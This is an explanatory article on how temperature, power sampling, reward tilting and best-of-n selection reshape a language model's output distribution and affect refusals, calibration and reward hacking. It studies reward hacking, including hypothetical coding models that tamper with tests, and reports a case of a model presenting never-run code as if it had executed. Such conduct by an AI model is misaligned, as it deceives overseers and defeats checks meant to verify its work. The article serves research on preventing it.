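# Sharpening and broadening a language model's output distribution: effects on aligned behavior

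## A language model's answers as a probability distribution

A language model is a program that takes a piece of text and computes the probability that each token in a fixed vocabulary comes next. Tokens are whole words, fragments of words or single characters. In an example from Stanford lecture slides, the text "So long and thanks for" is followed by "all" with a probability of 0.44, "the" with 0.33, "your" with 0.15 and "that" with 0.08. To write a text, the software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating this until it draws a token that marks the end. Because this process, called sampling, is random, ChatGPT or Claude can give two different answers to the same question.

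Often two answers to the same prompt differ only in wording. The difference matters more when one answer refuses a dangerous request and the other complies, or when one solves a programming task and the other tampers with the tests that check the solution. Developers can change these odds by concentrating the probability on fewer answers (sharpening) or spreading it over more (broadening). Neither change obviously makes a model better aligned, that is, more inclined to do what its developers and users intend.

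### From tokens to whole answers

Write $x$ for the prompt and $y$ for a complete answer made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi(y_T \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{T-1})$$

An answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.36. The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one. A model viewed as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over answers is called a policy. The word comes from reinforcement learning, where it means an agent's strategy for choosing actions, and the RLHF Book's *Definitions* applies it to language models in this sense.

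The mode is the single most probable answer to a prompt, and it may not resemble a typical sample. Suppose a model begins its answer with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time. After "Sure", it has ten equally likely continuations, so each of those answers has a probability of 0.06. After "Sorry", it gives the same stock sentence 90% of the time, so that answer has a probability of 0.36. The mode is therefore a refusal, even though the model complies in most samples. Greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step, would miss the mode because it would start with "Sure".

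Real models have too many possible answers to list. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, show that finding the mode is NP-hard in the worst case, so no known method is both efficient and certain to work. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, since it takes only the product above. The mode is also not always a good answer. Each additional token multiplies the answer's probability by a number no greater than one, which gives short answers an advantage unrelated to quality. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, encountered this bias when they trained models to prefer their own most likely answers.

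### Measuring spread and distance

Take an invented borderline request: a user asks which household cleaners give off toxic gas when mixed. The motive could be caution or malice. Suppose that a model refuses in 70% of samples, gives partial help in 20% (a general warning, say, without the combinations) and complies in 10%. Entropy puts a number on how spread out such a distribution is. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, introduced it for the study of signals. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$,

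$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

where an outcome of probability zero contributes nothing. For the example the three terms are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which add up to 0.80. The unit is the nat if the logarithm is the natural one; with base-2 logarithms, as in TU Berlin's *Entropy and Its Operational Meaning*, the same distribution has 1.16 bits. An even split among the three decisions would have 1.10 nats, the most that three outcomes allow, and a model that always refused would have zero. Raising $e$ to the entropy turns it into an effective number of options: about 2.2 for the 70/20/10 split and exactly 3 for the even one.

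Splits like this occur in practice. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent harmful requests to four mid-sized open models, 20 times each, across four temperature settings and five random seeds. One request for a copyrighted passage drew ten refusals, seven partial answers and three compliant answers, which is an entropy of about 1.00 nat.

The entropy depends heavily on what counts as an outcome. The figure of 0.80 nats is for the decision only, and counts every wording of a refusal as the same outcome. The entropy over complete answers is higher, often much higher. A model can vary its wording widely and still refuse every time, so we can infer little about one kind of entropy from the other.

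The entropy of a complete answer equals the sum, over all positions, of the average entropy of the next-token choice. *LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) divides this sum by the answer's length and exponentiates the result to get the "branching factor", roughly the number of plausible options per token. In the Llama models it studied, the usual training that turns a raw model into an assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five. At the start of an answer, it could fall from 12 to 1.2. A chat assistant's output distribution is therefore already fairly sharp before anyone changes its sampling settings.

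Entropy is a property of one distribution. To say how far a model has moved from where it began takes a second measure, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which compares two:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y) \log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The divergence is the average of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's two probabilities, weighted by the answer's probability under $P$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Its value also depends on which distribution is used as $P$. If further training moves the model in the example from 70/20/10 to 95% refusal, 4% partial help and 1% compliance, the divergence is 0.20 nats with the new distribution as $P$ and 0.34 nats with the old one. The second figure is larger because it gives more weight to partial help and compliance, which the new model rarely produces.

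KL divergence can also distinguish policies that have the same entropy. The table compares four invented policies for the same request, with each policy as $P$ and the original as $Q$.

| Policy | Refusal | Partial help | Compliance | Entropy (nats) | KL from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 | 0 |
| Even split | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.10 | 0.32 |
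| Sharpened toward refusal | 95% | 4% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Sharpened toward compliance | 1% | 4% | 95% | 0.22 | 2.03 |

The policies in the last two rows have the same entropy but behave in opposite ways. Their KL divergences from the original model differ only because that model was more likely to refuse than comply. If it had been more likely to comply, the compliant policy would have had the lower divergence. Neither entropy nor KL divergence measures which answer is right.

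The KL divergence between two models' distributions over complete answers can be broken down by token, much as entropy can. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) proves that it equals the sum of the divergences between the models' next-token distributions, averaged over the beginnings of answers that the first model would write. Developers can therefore estimate it during training from the model's own samples.

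### How training shapes the distribution

A model first learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues documents and has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer then continues the same kind of training on prompts paired with good answers, which raises the probability of similar answers.

Many qualities are easier to recognize than to demonstrate, so developers train a separate reward model to score answers for them. People mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and from many such pairs the reward model learns to give any answer a single number, which is higher for the kind people preferred. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy (the language model being trained) writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones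 more probable.

Left alone, this process can go wrong, because the reward model has errors and a policy that seeks high scores may find them. The usual remedy, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets it out, is to subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, often the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. Training then seeks the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x, y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

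Here $r$ is the score, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model and $\beta$ is the penalty per nat of distance from it. The penalty is meant to prevent what Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls "over-optimization", in which the model learns too much from one reward and does worse outside the conditions of its training.

Some tasks need no reward model because a program can compare a mathematical result with the known solution or run tests on code. In the common form of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, the model writes several answers to one prompt, a checker scores them, and training shifts probability toward those that did better than the rest of the group. Developers often leave out the KL penalty here, according to Mittal and colleagues, so nothing in the objective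 keeps the policy close to its starting point. The checker also only approximates the goal. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that a checker that looks only at final results rewards a lucky guess with invented reasoning as much as a sound derivation.

### Four interventions and four outcomes

Temperature and best-of-n sampling change how concentrated a policy is without changing the trained model. Temperature sharpens or broadens the distribution from which each token is sampled. Best-of-n draws several answers and returns the one with the highest score. Entropy terms and distillation change the model itself. An entropy term in the training objective rewards the policy for staying random or, with the sign reversed, for becoming less random. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes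 rewarding randomness as a widely used way to encourage exploration. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the output of another, the teacher.

The effects of sharpening and broadening on alignment fall into four groups, of which reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, is the most studied. The score used in training is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality that developers want but cannot measure directly. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a shift of probability toward answers that score highly on the proxy while the true reward falls. It matters because the rising score makes the training look successful.

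A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Users and automatic monitors need calibration to decide which answers to check.

Refusal consistency is how often repeated samples for one prompt give the same decision. The 70/20/10 model would usually pass a single test of the borderline request, but someone who sent the request ten times would have about a 65% chance of getting at least one fully compliant answer. A low compliance rate therefore gives very little protection against a user who keeps resending a dangerous request.

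Robustness across prompts is how well a behavior holds when the wording, topic or setting changes. It matters because users send many prompts that developers haven't tested. Robustness is separate from refusal consistency because a policy has a different distribution for each prompt. A model could always refuse one phrasing of a harmful request and always comply with another. It would still be unsafe, even though its decisions would be perfectly consistent and have zero entropy on both prompts.

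### Concentrated toward what?

The two sharpened policies in the table suggest that whether it helps to make a model more or less concentrated depends on which outputs it concentrates on. Low temperature favors tokens that already have high probability under the model. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning favor outputs with high reward, and distillation favors outputs typical of the teacher. Each method can produce a sharp distribution, but there is no reason to expect the same behavior from all of them.

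Experiments on mathematics show how much the target can matter. A model's own most likely answers are a reasonable target in moderation. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers per problem and kept the one to which the model gave the highest probability, which often beat greedy decoding on reasoning tasks. Mittal and colleagues went further, using reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model that solved 58.3% of the Math-500 test problems, in two ways. One run rewarded correct final answers and ended at 66.9%. The other rewarded answers for being probable under the starting model. It reached 63.5% at its best checkpoint and then collapsed to 19.6%, even though the training reward kept rising in runs of this kind. The collapse was largely due to the advantage this objective gave short answers. When the researchers fixed the length of the answers in training, the same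 objective ended at 60.0%.

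## What sharpening and broadening mean

Researchers use "sharpening" for several different operations. Lowering the temperature changes the probabilities of individual tokens, while a power distribution changes the probabilities of complete answers. Tilting toward a reward can also concentrate a model's output, but on high-scoring answers, and the score may have little to do with the model's original probabilities. For the same request, lowering the temperature can make a model comply more often, while sharpening the distribution over complete answers can make it refuse more often.

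### Temperature: one token at a time

Let $p(v)$ be the probability that a model gives to token $v$ after the text so far. At temperature $T$, the software samples from

$$p_T(v) = \frac{p(v)^{1/T}}{\sum_{w} p(w)^{1/T}}$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 changes nothing. At 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the software squares every probability and rescales the results to add up to one. At 2 it takes square roots.

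Suppose a single token determines whether the model refuses, partially helps or complies, with the same 70/20/10 split. Temperature 0.5 squares the probabilities to 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, and dividing by their sum gives about 91/7/2. Temperature 2 takes square roots instead, which gives about 52/28/20 after normalization. Entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.35 nats at temperature 0.5 and rises to 1.02 at temperature 2. The order of the options stays the same, so no temperature makes this model comply more often than it refuses. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding and the model always refuses. As the temperature rises without limit, the probabilities approach an even split, which produces gibberish when spread over a real vocabulary.

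*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) points out that temperature is limited mainly because it rescales each token's probability without regard to how that token affects the probabilities of the tokens after it.

### Powers: whole answers at once

The power distribution applies an exponent to complete answers instead:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

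A power $\alpha$ above 1 sharpens the distribution, and a power between 0 and 1 broadens it. If one answer is twice as likely as another under the original model, it is sixteen times as likely at $\alpha = 4$, the value most experiments use. As $\alpha$ grows, all the probability moves to the mode.

Squaring is the same as a temperature of 0.5 for answers one token long, but not for longer ones. In the earlier example, a model starts with "Sure" 60% of the time and then complies in one of ten equally likely wordings. Suppose that the other 40% of the time it gives the same stock refusal, starting with "Sorry".

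A temperature of 0.5 squares each token's probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. The first token is "Sure" with probability 0.6 or "Sorry" with probability 0.4. The squares are 0.36 and 0.16, so compliance rises from 60% to 69%. The ten wordings that can follow "Sure" are equally likely and remain so. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers instead lowers compliance to 18%, because the probability of complying is split among ten wordings. Each wording has a probability of 0.06 and a square of 0.0036, so the ten squares add up to 0.036, compared with 0.16 for the refusal.

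Broadening has the opposite effects. A temperature of 2 lowers compliance from 60% to 55%, while taking square roots of whole-answer probabilities raises it from 60% to 79%.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, prove how the power distribution is related to low-temperature sampling. A token's probability under the power distribution is its low-temperature weight multiplied by a correction factor, then renormalized. The factor is the sum of the probabilities of all possible continuations, each raised to the power $\alpha$, and it is smaller when the model has more ways to continue. In the example, the factor is 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 after "Sure" and 1 after "Sorry", which turns the weights 0.36 and 0.16 into 0.036 and 0.16. Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, show that the gap between the two distributions can come arbitrarily close to the maximum,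 even for two-token answers.

A power distribution favors behaviors that a model expresses in few ways. A stock refusal would become more likely, and so would a stock way of cheating on a test, regardless of safety or accuracy. Evaluators who report the effect of "sharpening" on refusals therefore need to specify which operation they used.

### Tilting toward a reward

Temperature and powers use only the model's own probabilities. Tilting brings in a score from outside by multiplying each answer's probability by the exponential of its reward. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, put powers and tilting into one formula, which they call the tempered and tilted distribution:

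$$\pi_{\alpha,\beta}(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

$Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the reward $r$ affects them. This $\beta$ is the inverse of the one in the RLHF objective, where the same letter stood for the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference model. A larger $\beta$ in that objective therefore means the reward changes the distribution less.

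With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the formula gives the original model. With $\beta = 0$ and any other $\alpha$, it gives the power distribution. With $\alpha = 1$ and a positive $\beta$, it gives the exact optimum of RLHF with a KL penalty. With $\alpha = 0$, the distribution depends only on the reward. Temperature fits the formula only when the formula is applied to each next-token distribution separately.

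Powers and tilting combine neatly because raising a distribution to a power is a kind of tilt. If developers add $(\alpha - 1)\log p(y \mid x)$ to the reward, the exponential turns that term into $p^{\alpha-1}$, and multiplying by the original $p$ gives $p^{\alpha}$. Rewarding a model only for the log-probability of its answers therefore trains it toward a power distribution. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) gives the exact power as one plus the inverse of the KL penalty, so a penalty of 1 squares the probabilities and a penalty of one third raises them to the fourth power.

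The table applies the formula to the 70/20/10 model, treating each decision as one answer. It uses an invented reward model that overvalues helpfulness, scoring refusal 0, partial help 1 and compliance 2.

| Operation | α | β | Refusal | Partial help | Compliance | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 70.0% | 20.0% | 10.0% | 0.80 |
| Squaring | 2 | 0 | 90.7% | 7.4% | 1.9% | 0.35 |
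| Square root | 0.5 | 0 | 52.3% | 27.9% | 19.8% | 1.02 |
| Weak tilt | 1 | 1 | 35.3% | 27.4% | 37.3% | 1.09 |
| Strong tilt | 1 | 3 | 1.6% | 8.9% | 89.5% | 0.38 |
| Squaring and strong tilt | 2 | 3 | 9.2% | 15.1% | 75.7% | 0.72 |

The weak tilt broadens the policy almost to an even split, because the reward favors compliance, which the model originally made less likely. A stronger tilt sharpens the policy around compliance. Squaring gives nearly the same entropy as the strong tilt but the opposite behavior. Applying both leaves the policy less concentrated than applying either alone.

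How much weight to give the model and the reward depends on which is more reliable. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino tested this on multiple-choice science questions, where each answer is a single letter, so the formula can be computed exactly. They paired LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that reads text and images, with an artificial reward model whose error rate they controlled, and used 200 questions with known answers to find the best $\alpha$ and $\beta$. When the reward model was accurate, the best $\alpha$ was close to zero, so the model's own probabilities hardly counted. At middling accuracy, the best $\alpha$ was higher. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing, the best $\beta$ was negative, so the reward was useful mainly as a sign of what to avoid. Developers without trusted answers to calibrate on would not know which of these cases applied to them.

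### The argument for sharpening

Developers had found that models can improve by training on their own outputs, although such training cannot create information that the model lacks. In December 2024, Huang and colleagues introduced the idea of a "sharpening mechanism" to explain this improvement. They proposed that a good answer can be present in a model but hard to find. Scoring an answer is far easier than finding the most likely one, so a model may be better at scoring answers than at writing them. It could therefore improve by concentrating on the answers it already scores highly.

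In this usage, sharpening means moving probability toward answers with a high "self-reward", a score computed from the model alone. The simplest such score is log-probability. This definition is narrower than concentration in general, and it excludes shifting probability toward answers favored by an outside reward. The argument is that a model's most likely answer tends to be a good one and sharpening moves probability to that answer, so sharpening improves the model's behavior without new information. The conclusion depends on both premises, and experiments have found problems with each.

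### Is the likeliest answer a good one?

On mathematics it often is. When Huang and colleagues sampled solutions from the small open model Phi-3.5-mini, the correct ones were noticeably more probable than the incorrect ones. Tomihari and Sato give the exact condition for this to help. Write $r^*$ for the true reward. As the power increases, the expected true reward changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\alpha}[r^*] = \mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_\alpha}\!\left(r^*,\ \log p\right)$$

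A little more sharpening helps when the covariance is positive, meaning that better answers tend to be more probable, and hurts when better answers tend to be less probable. In the ten-wordings example, the refusal is more probable than any one compliant answer, so sharpening whole answers improves the model if the request is dangerous and makes it worse if the request is harmless.

Tomihari and Sato also tested the condition. On Math-500, power sampling (drawing answers approximately from the power distribution) raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, from 50.8% to 71.4%. As a control, they ran the same procedure on a model with random weights. The average log-probability per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, so the sharpening worked, but accuracy stayed at zero. They also designed artificial rewards to agree or disagree with the model's log-probability, and found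 that the gain from sharpening grew roughly with the covariance.

The premise can also fail because of wording alone. In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) observed that "computer" and "PC" split the probability of one answer, so a wrong answer with a single wording can come out ahead. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that, for multiple-choice questions, regrouping the wordings cannot change the top choice if it leads the runner-up by more than the total probability of all other strings. The ten-wordings model does not meet this condition, because the refusal leads the next answer by 0.34 and the nine remaining wordings total 0.54.

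For alignment, a more worrying failure is a model whose training has made an exploit its most likely answer. Sharpening can then amplify the exploit, because the model's probabilities don't show that it is wrong. For example, a coding model might solve a task honestly 70% of the time, spread evenly over 100 different programs, and tamper with the tests 30% of the time, always using the same line of code. If the first token determines whether it tampers, a temperature of 0.5 cuts tampering to 16%. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and renormalizing raises it to 95%, because the tampered answer was already the most likely single answer. If further training raises tampering to 60%, a temperature of 0.5 amplifies it too, to 69%.

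Training on a model's own confidence can compound such errors. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that every method of this type it examined improved at first and then collapsed. On a given problem, training strengthened whichever answer the model initially favored, right or wrong. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), the model answered each problem several times, and training treated the majority answer as correct. Performance rose at first, then fell sharply as the majority answers became less accurate and the model trained on its own mistakes. When the researchers excluded the wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable, which suggests that those answers, rather than the training method, were the main cause of the collapse.

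### Does sharpening reach the likeliest answer?

Temperature cannot do this directly because it adjusts the probabilities of individual tokens, not complete answers. Sampling exactly from the power distribution is also infeasible because its denominator sums over every possible answer. The earlier *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed an approximate method based on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The method drafts part of an answer, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and decides whether to keep the new version. The decision depends only on ratios of probabilities, so the sum cancels. If the process ran for long enough, the drafts would follow the power distribution. Karan and Du reported that a base model sampled this way matched, and sometimes beat, one trained by reinforcement learning.

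The method is slow, requiring about 8.8 times as much computation as ordinary sampling on Math-500, according to Ji and colleagues. They instead estimate the correction factor from short trial continuations and report a more than tenfold speedup. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes another fast method, which develops many partial answers in parallel, weights each one, and occasionally copies the heavily weighted ones and drops the rest.

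Talwar and colleagues argue that none of these methods reaches the power distribution on a realistic budget. In the original method, the log-probabilities of two drafts differ by tens of nats, so the software almost always keeps the more probable one and the process becomes a simple uphill search. In their test of Power-SMC, the effective number of partial answers dropped from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens, and the final answers had only six distinct beginnings. They then tried a crude substitute that ignores the power distribution. Every 64 tokens, it kept the four most probable of 16 partial answers and copied them.

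They also fine-tuned models to match the power distribution directly, which came much closer to it. The table gives their accuracies on Math-500. Temperature 0.25 is the token-level counterpart of $\alpha = 4$.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B base | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
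| Copying the most probable partial answers | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Fine-tuning to match the power distribution | collapsed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

The crude substitute came within about a point of Power-SMC on all three models. Fine-tuning gave the best result on one model and a worse result than Power-SMC on another. On the base model, fine-tuning collapsed into answers that were far too short, because short answers are more probable. The approximate methods avoided this problem because they never got close enough to the target distribution.

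Mittal and colleagues reached much the same conclusion from training experiments. Rewarding Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for likely answers eventually made it collapse, but weaker forms of sharpening worked well on the same model. Power sampling scored 65.8% on Math-500. Beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial answers at every step, scored 69.2%, more than training on correct answers achieved. Mittal and colleagues conclude that sampling methods help largely because limited computing power keeps them from fully optimizing their objective. This is a problem for the argument for sharpening, which includes no reason why stopping short of the likeliest answer should be better than finding it.

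They also varied how much correctness counted relative to the model's own probabilities, using the tempered and tilted distribution as the target. Giving correctness more weight improved accuracy and made training more stable. Adding a little sharpening ($\alpha = 1.25$) sometimes helped slightly on harder problems.

### Does behavior improve?

Sharpening usually improves results on reasoning tests, and a low temperature alone provides most of the gain. For the Qwen2.5-7B base model in the table, it supplied about three quarters of the improvement from ordinary sampling to Power-SMC. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same model, with 35.9% for ordinary sampling, 62.3% at low temperature and 71.9% for their own version of power sampling. Their version rewrites answers from points where the next-token entropy jumps, on the theory that the answer could go in substantially different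 directions there, such as toward different proof strategies.

Zhou and colleagues provide the best evidence that power sampling does more than pick likely answers. They compared it with drawing several ordinary answers and keeping the one with the highest average log-probability, using about the same number of tokens. Power sampling did better in all six comparisons, and in five of six when the alternative chose among low-temperature samples instead. This does not quite refute Talwar and colleagues, because their substitute for power sampling selects among partial answers and is a stronger baseline. Zhou and colleagues also found that their method produces more probable answers than the alternatives, which is consistent with better search explaining the gains.

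The gains shrink or disappear on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. On 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, power sampling and ordinary sampling at temperature 0.6 both scored 10.0%, while greedy decoding scored 11.1%. On 30 problems from 2025, power sampling scored 13.8% and greedy decoding scored 13.3%. Across both sets, power sampling also raised the share of responses with no final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Mittal and colleagues found that, with a newer 4B model, power sampling and beam search did worse than ordinary sampling on competition problems.

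Sharpening can also lower accuracy when a system combines several answers. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight answers per problem and took a majority vote, then repeated the vote with each answer weighted as the power distribution would weight it. The weighted vote was less accurate in seven of nine combinations of model and test. In the worst case, on competition mathematics, accuracy fell from 34.1% to 15.7%.

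Their explanation is a real case of the effect in the ten-wordings example. Several moderately likely solutions may lead to the right answer while one very likely solution leads to a wrong one. Ordinary voting adds up the right solutions, but raising probabilities to the power of 4 lets the single very likely solution outweigh them. In one setting they examined closely, the typical probability of the correct answer rose from 0.43 to 0.46, but its typical lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 0.13 to −0.07.

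Yang and colleagues identify a second problem, which is that the same power has very different effects on different prompts. For powers slightly above 1, the KL divergence from the original model is approximately

$$\frac{(\alpha-1)^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}\left(\log p\right)$$

so a prompt whose answers vary widely in log-probability moves much further than one whose answers are about equally likely. A setting that barely changes one prompt can nearly collapse another. Weighting answers by their rank, with a cap on the advantage of the top ones, removed most of the damage. The largest remaining loss was one percentage point.

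These experiments all use mathematics, code or science questions. None measured whether a sharpened model refuses dangerous requests, tells the truth or avoids tampering with the tests when it writes code. The experiment with the faulty reward model comes closest, and Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino list safety objectives, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), as future work. The results on mathematics may not carry over to these behaviors. Those results depend on correct answers being more likely than wrong ones, and whether safe answers are more likely than unsafe ones depends on the model's training and the prompt.

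Accuracy scores can also miss changes that matter for alignment. Tomihari and Sato describe one geometry problem that Qwen2.5-Math-7B got wrong at low temperature and right with power sampling. The power-sampled solution included Python code that was never run, but presented a result as if it had been. The grader checked only the final answer, so it marked the solution correct.

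## Choosing the best of n answers

Sampling exactly from a tilted distribution is infeasible, as it is for a power distribution. Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect and needs only two practical operations, drawing answers and scoring them. For each prompt, the software

1. draws $n$ answers independently from the model,
2. scores each answer with a reward model, and
3. returns the answer with the highest score.

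Developers can raise $n$ or switch to another reward model without any training. The cost is $n$ times as much sampling for every prompt.

Choosing by score does not always sharpen a policy. One example is the 70/20/10 model for the borderline request, with answers scored by the reward model that overvalues helpfulness. With four samples, the software returns a refusal only if all four are refusals, which has a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. It returns a compliant answer if at least one of the four complies (34%) and partial help in the remaining 42% of cases. The entropy rises from 0.80 to 1.07 nats. With 16 samples, compliance reaches 81% and the entropy falls to 0.50 nats. As with tilting, the policy first broadens and then sharpens around the answer the reward model scores highest as selection gets stronger.

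### How far selection moves the model

Rank all the answers a model might give to a prompt by their scores, and give each a quantile $u$ between 0 (the lowest score) and 1 (the highest), so that an ordinary sample is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale. The best of $n$ samples lands below $u$ only if all of them do, which has a probability of $u^n$. The density of the returned answer's quantile is therefore $n u^{n-1}$, and its mean is

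$$\mathbb{E}[u] = \frac{n}{n+1}$$

Four samples give an expected quantile of 0.80, and 16 samples give 0.94.

The same density shows how far the policy moves. Selection multiplies the probability of an answer at quantile $u$ by $n u^{n-1}$, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor. Among returned answers, $\log u$ averages $-1/n$, so

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

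where $\pi_n$ is the policy that best-of-n produces. The divergence is 0.64 nats for $n = 4$ and 1.84 nats for $n = 16$, whatever the model and the reward model. The formula is exact when rewards are continuous, so that no two answers tie. With ties it is an upper bound. The borderline request has only three different scores, and its divergences are 0.47 and 1.67 nats.

Best-of-n gains a lot of reward relative to how far it shifts the model's output distribution. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) calculated the highest average reward that any method could reach at each KL divergence from the original model. They measured best-of-n and three common training methods, PPO, GRPO and DPO, on a safety task and a summarization task. Best-of-n came close to the limit throughout, while the training methods fell well short of it. However,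 a higher reward is useful only to the extent that the reward measures the behavior we want.

### How selection finds a flaw

Suppose that 1% of a coding model's answers contain a trick that earns the reward model's highest scores. Best-of-n returns one of these answers whenever at least one is among the $n$ samples, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. Suppose also that these answers have a true reward of 0 and that the true reward of every other answer equals its quantile.

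| n | Expected proxy quantile | KL from the original (nats) | Chance of a flawed answer | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.0% | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 3.9% | 0.76 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 1.84 | 14.9% | 0.79 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 47% | 0.51 |
| 256 | 0.996 | 4.55 | 92% | 0.08 |

The average true reward peaks at 0.81 with nine or ten samples and then collapses, while the proxy reward keeps rising. This reward model ranks 99% of answers perfectly, so an evaluator who checked its scores on ordinary samples would conclude that it was excellent. An evaluator who tested the language model without selection would see the trick in about one answer in a hundred.

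Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models in 2022. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Similarly, the highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model has overestimated. More bidders, or more samples, make a large overestimate more likely.

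### Finding the point to stop

Khalaf and colleagues call the setting beyond which the true reward falls, even though the proxy reward and the KL divergence keep rising, the hacking threshold. In the example it is about ten samples. They also present a theorem that the average true reward has at most one turning point as $n$ grows, which leaves four possible regimes:

- The true reward keeps improving.
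- It improves and then declines, which is reward hacking.
- It declines and then improves, which they call "reward grokking".
- It declines from the start.

Increasing $n$ eventually does harm if the answers at the very top of the ranking get worse as their scores rise, and eventually helps if they get better. The theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but a decline is inevitable only in some of these cases.

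The theorem is also too general as stated, because it allows any bounded true reward. Suppose that an answer has a true reward of 1 if its proxy quantile is below 0.5 or between 0.90 and 0.95, and 0 otherwise. The average true reward of the chosen answer is 0.55 for one sample, 0.21 for five, 0.26 for 13 and 0.07 for 50, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion holds if the true reward changes direction at most once along the proxy ranking. Developers who can't confirm this should measure performance across the whole range of $n$ they might use, because it can fall, recover and fall again as $n$ grows.

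HedgeTune, an algorithm from the same paper, estimates the threshold from a set of answers that have both proxy and true scores. It converts the proxy scores to quantiles and looks for the $n$ at which the average true reward stops changing:

$$\int_0^1 r^*(u)\,(1 + n \log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

Here $r^*(u)$ is the true reward of answers at quantile $u$. Developers need true rewards only once, for calibration, and could get them from a stronger reward model that takes too much compute to run on every answer.

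Developers can also keep $n$ large and select less greedily. Soft best-of-n draws $n$ answers and picks one at random, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the score and $\beta$ has the same role as in tilting. If four answers score 0, 1, 2 and 3, the top one is picked 64% of the time at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary sampling, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches best-of-n. HedgeTune chooses the $\beta$ at which the covariance between the true reward and the proxy quantile is zero among the selected answers. Sharpening toward a model's most likely answers stops helping under a similar condition, with log-probability in place of the proxy quantile.

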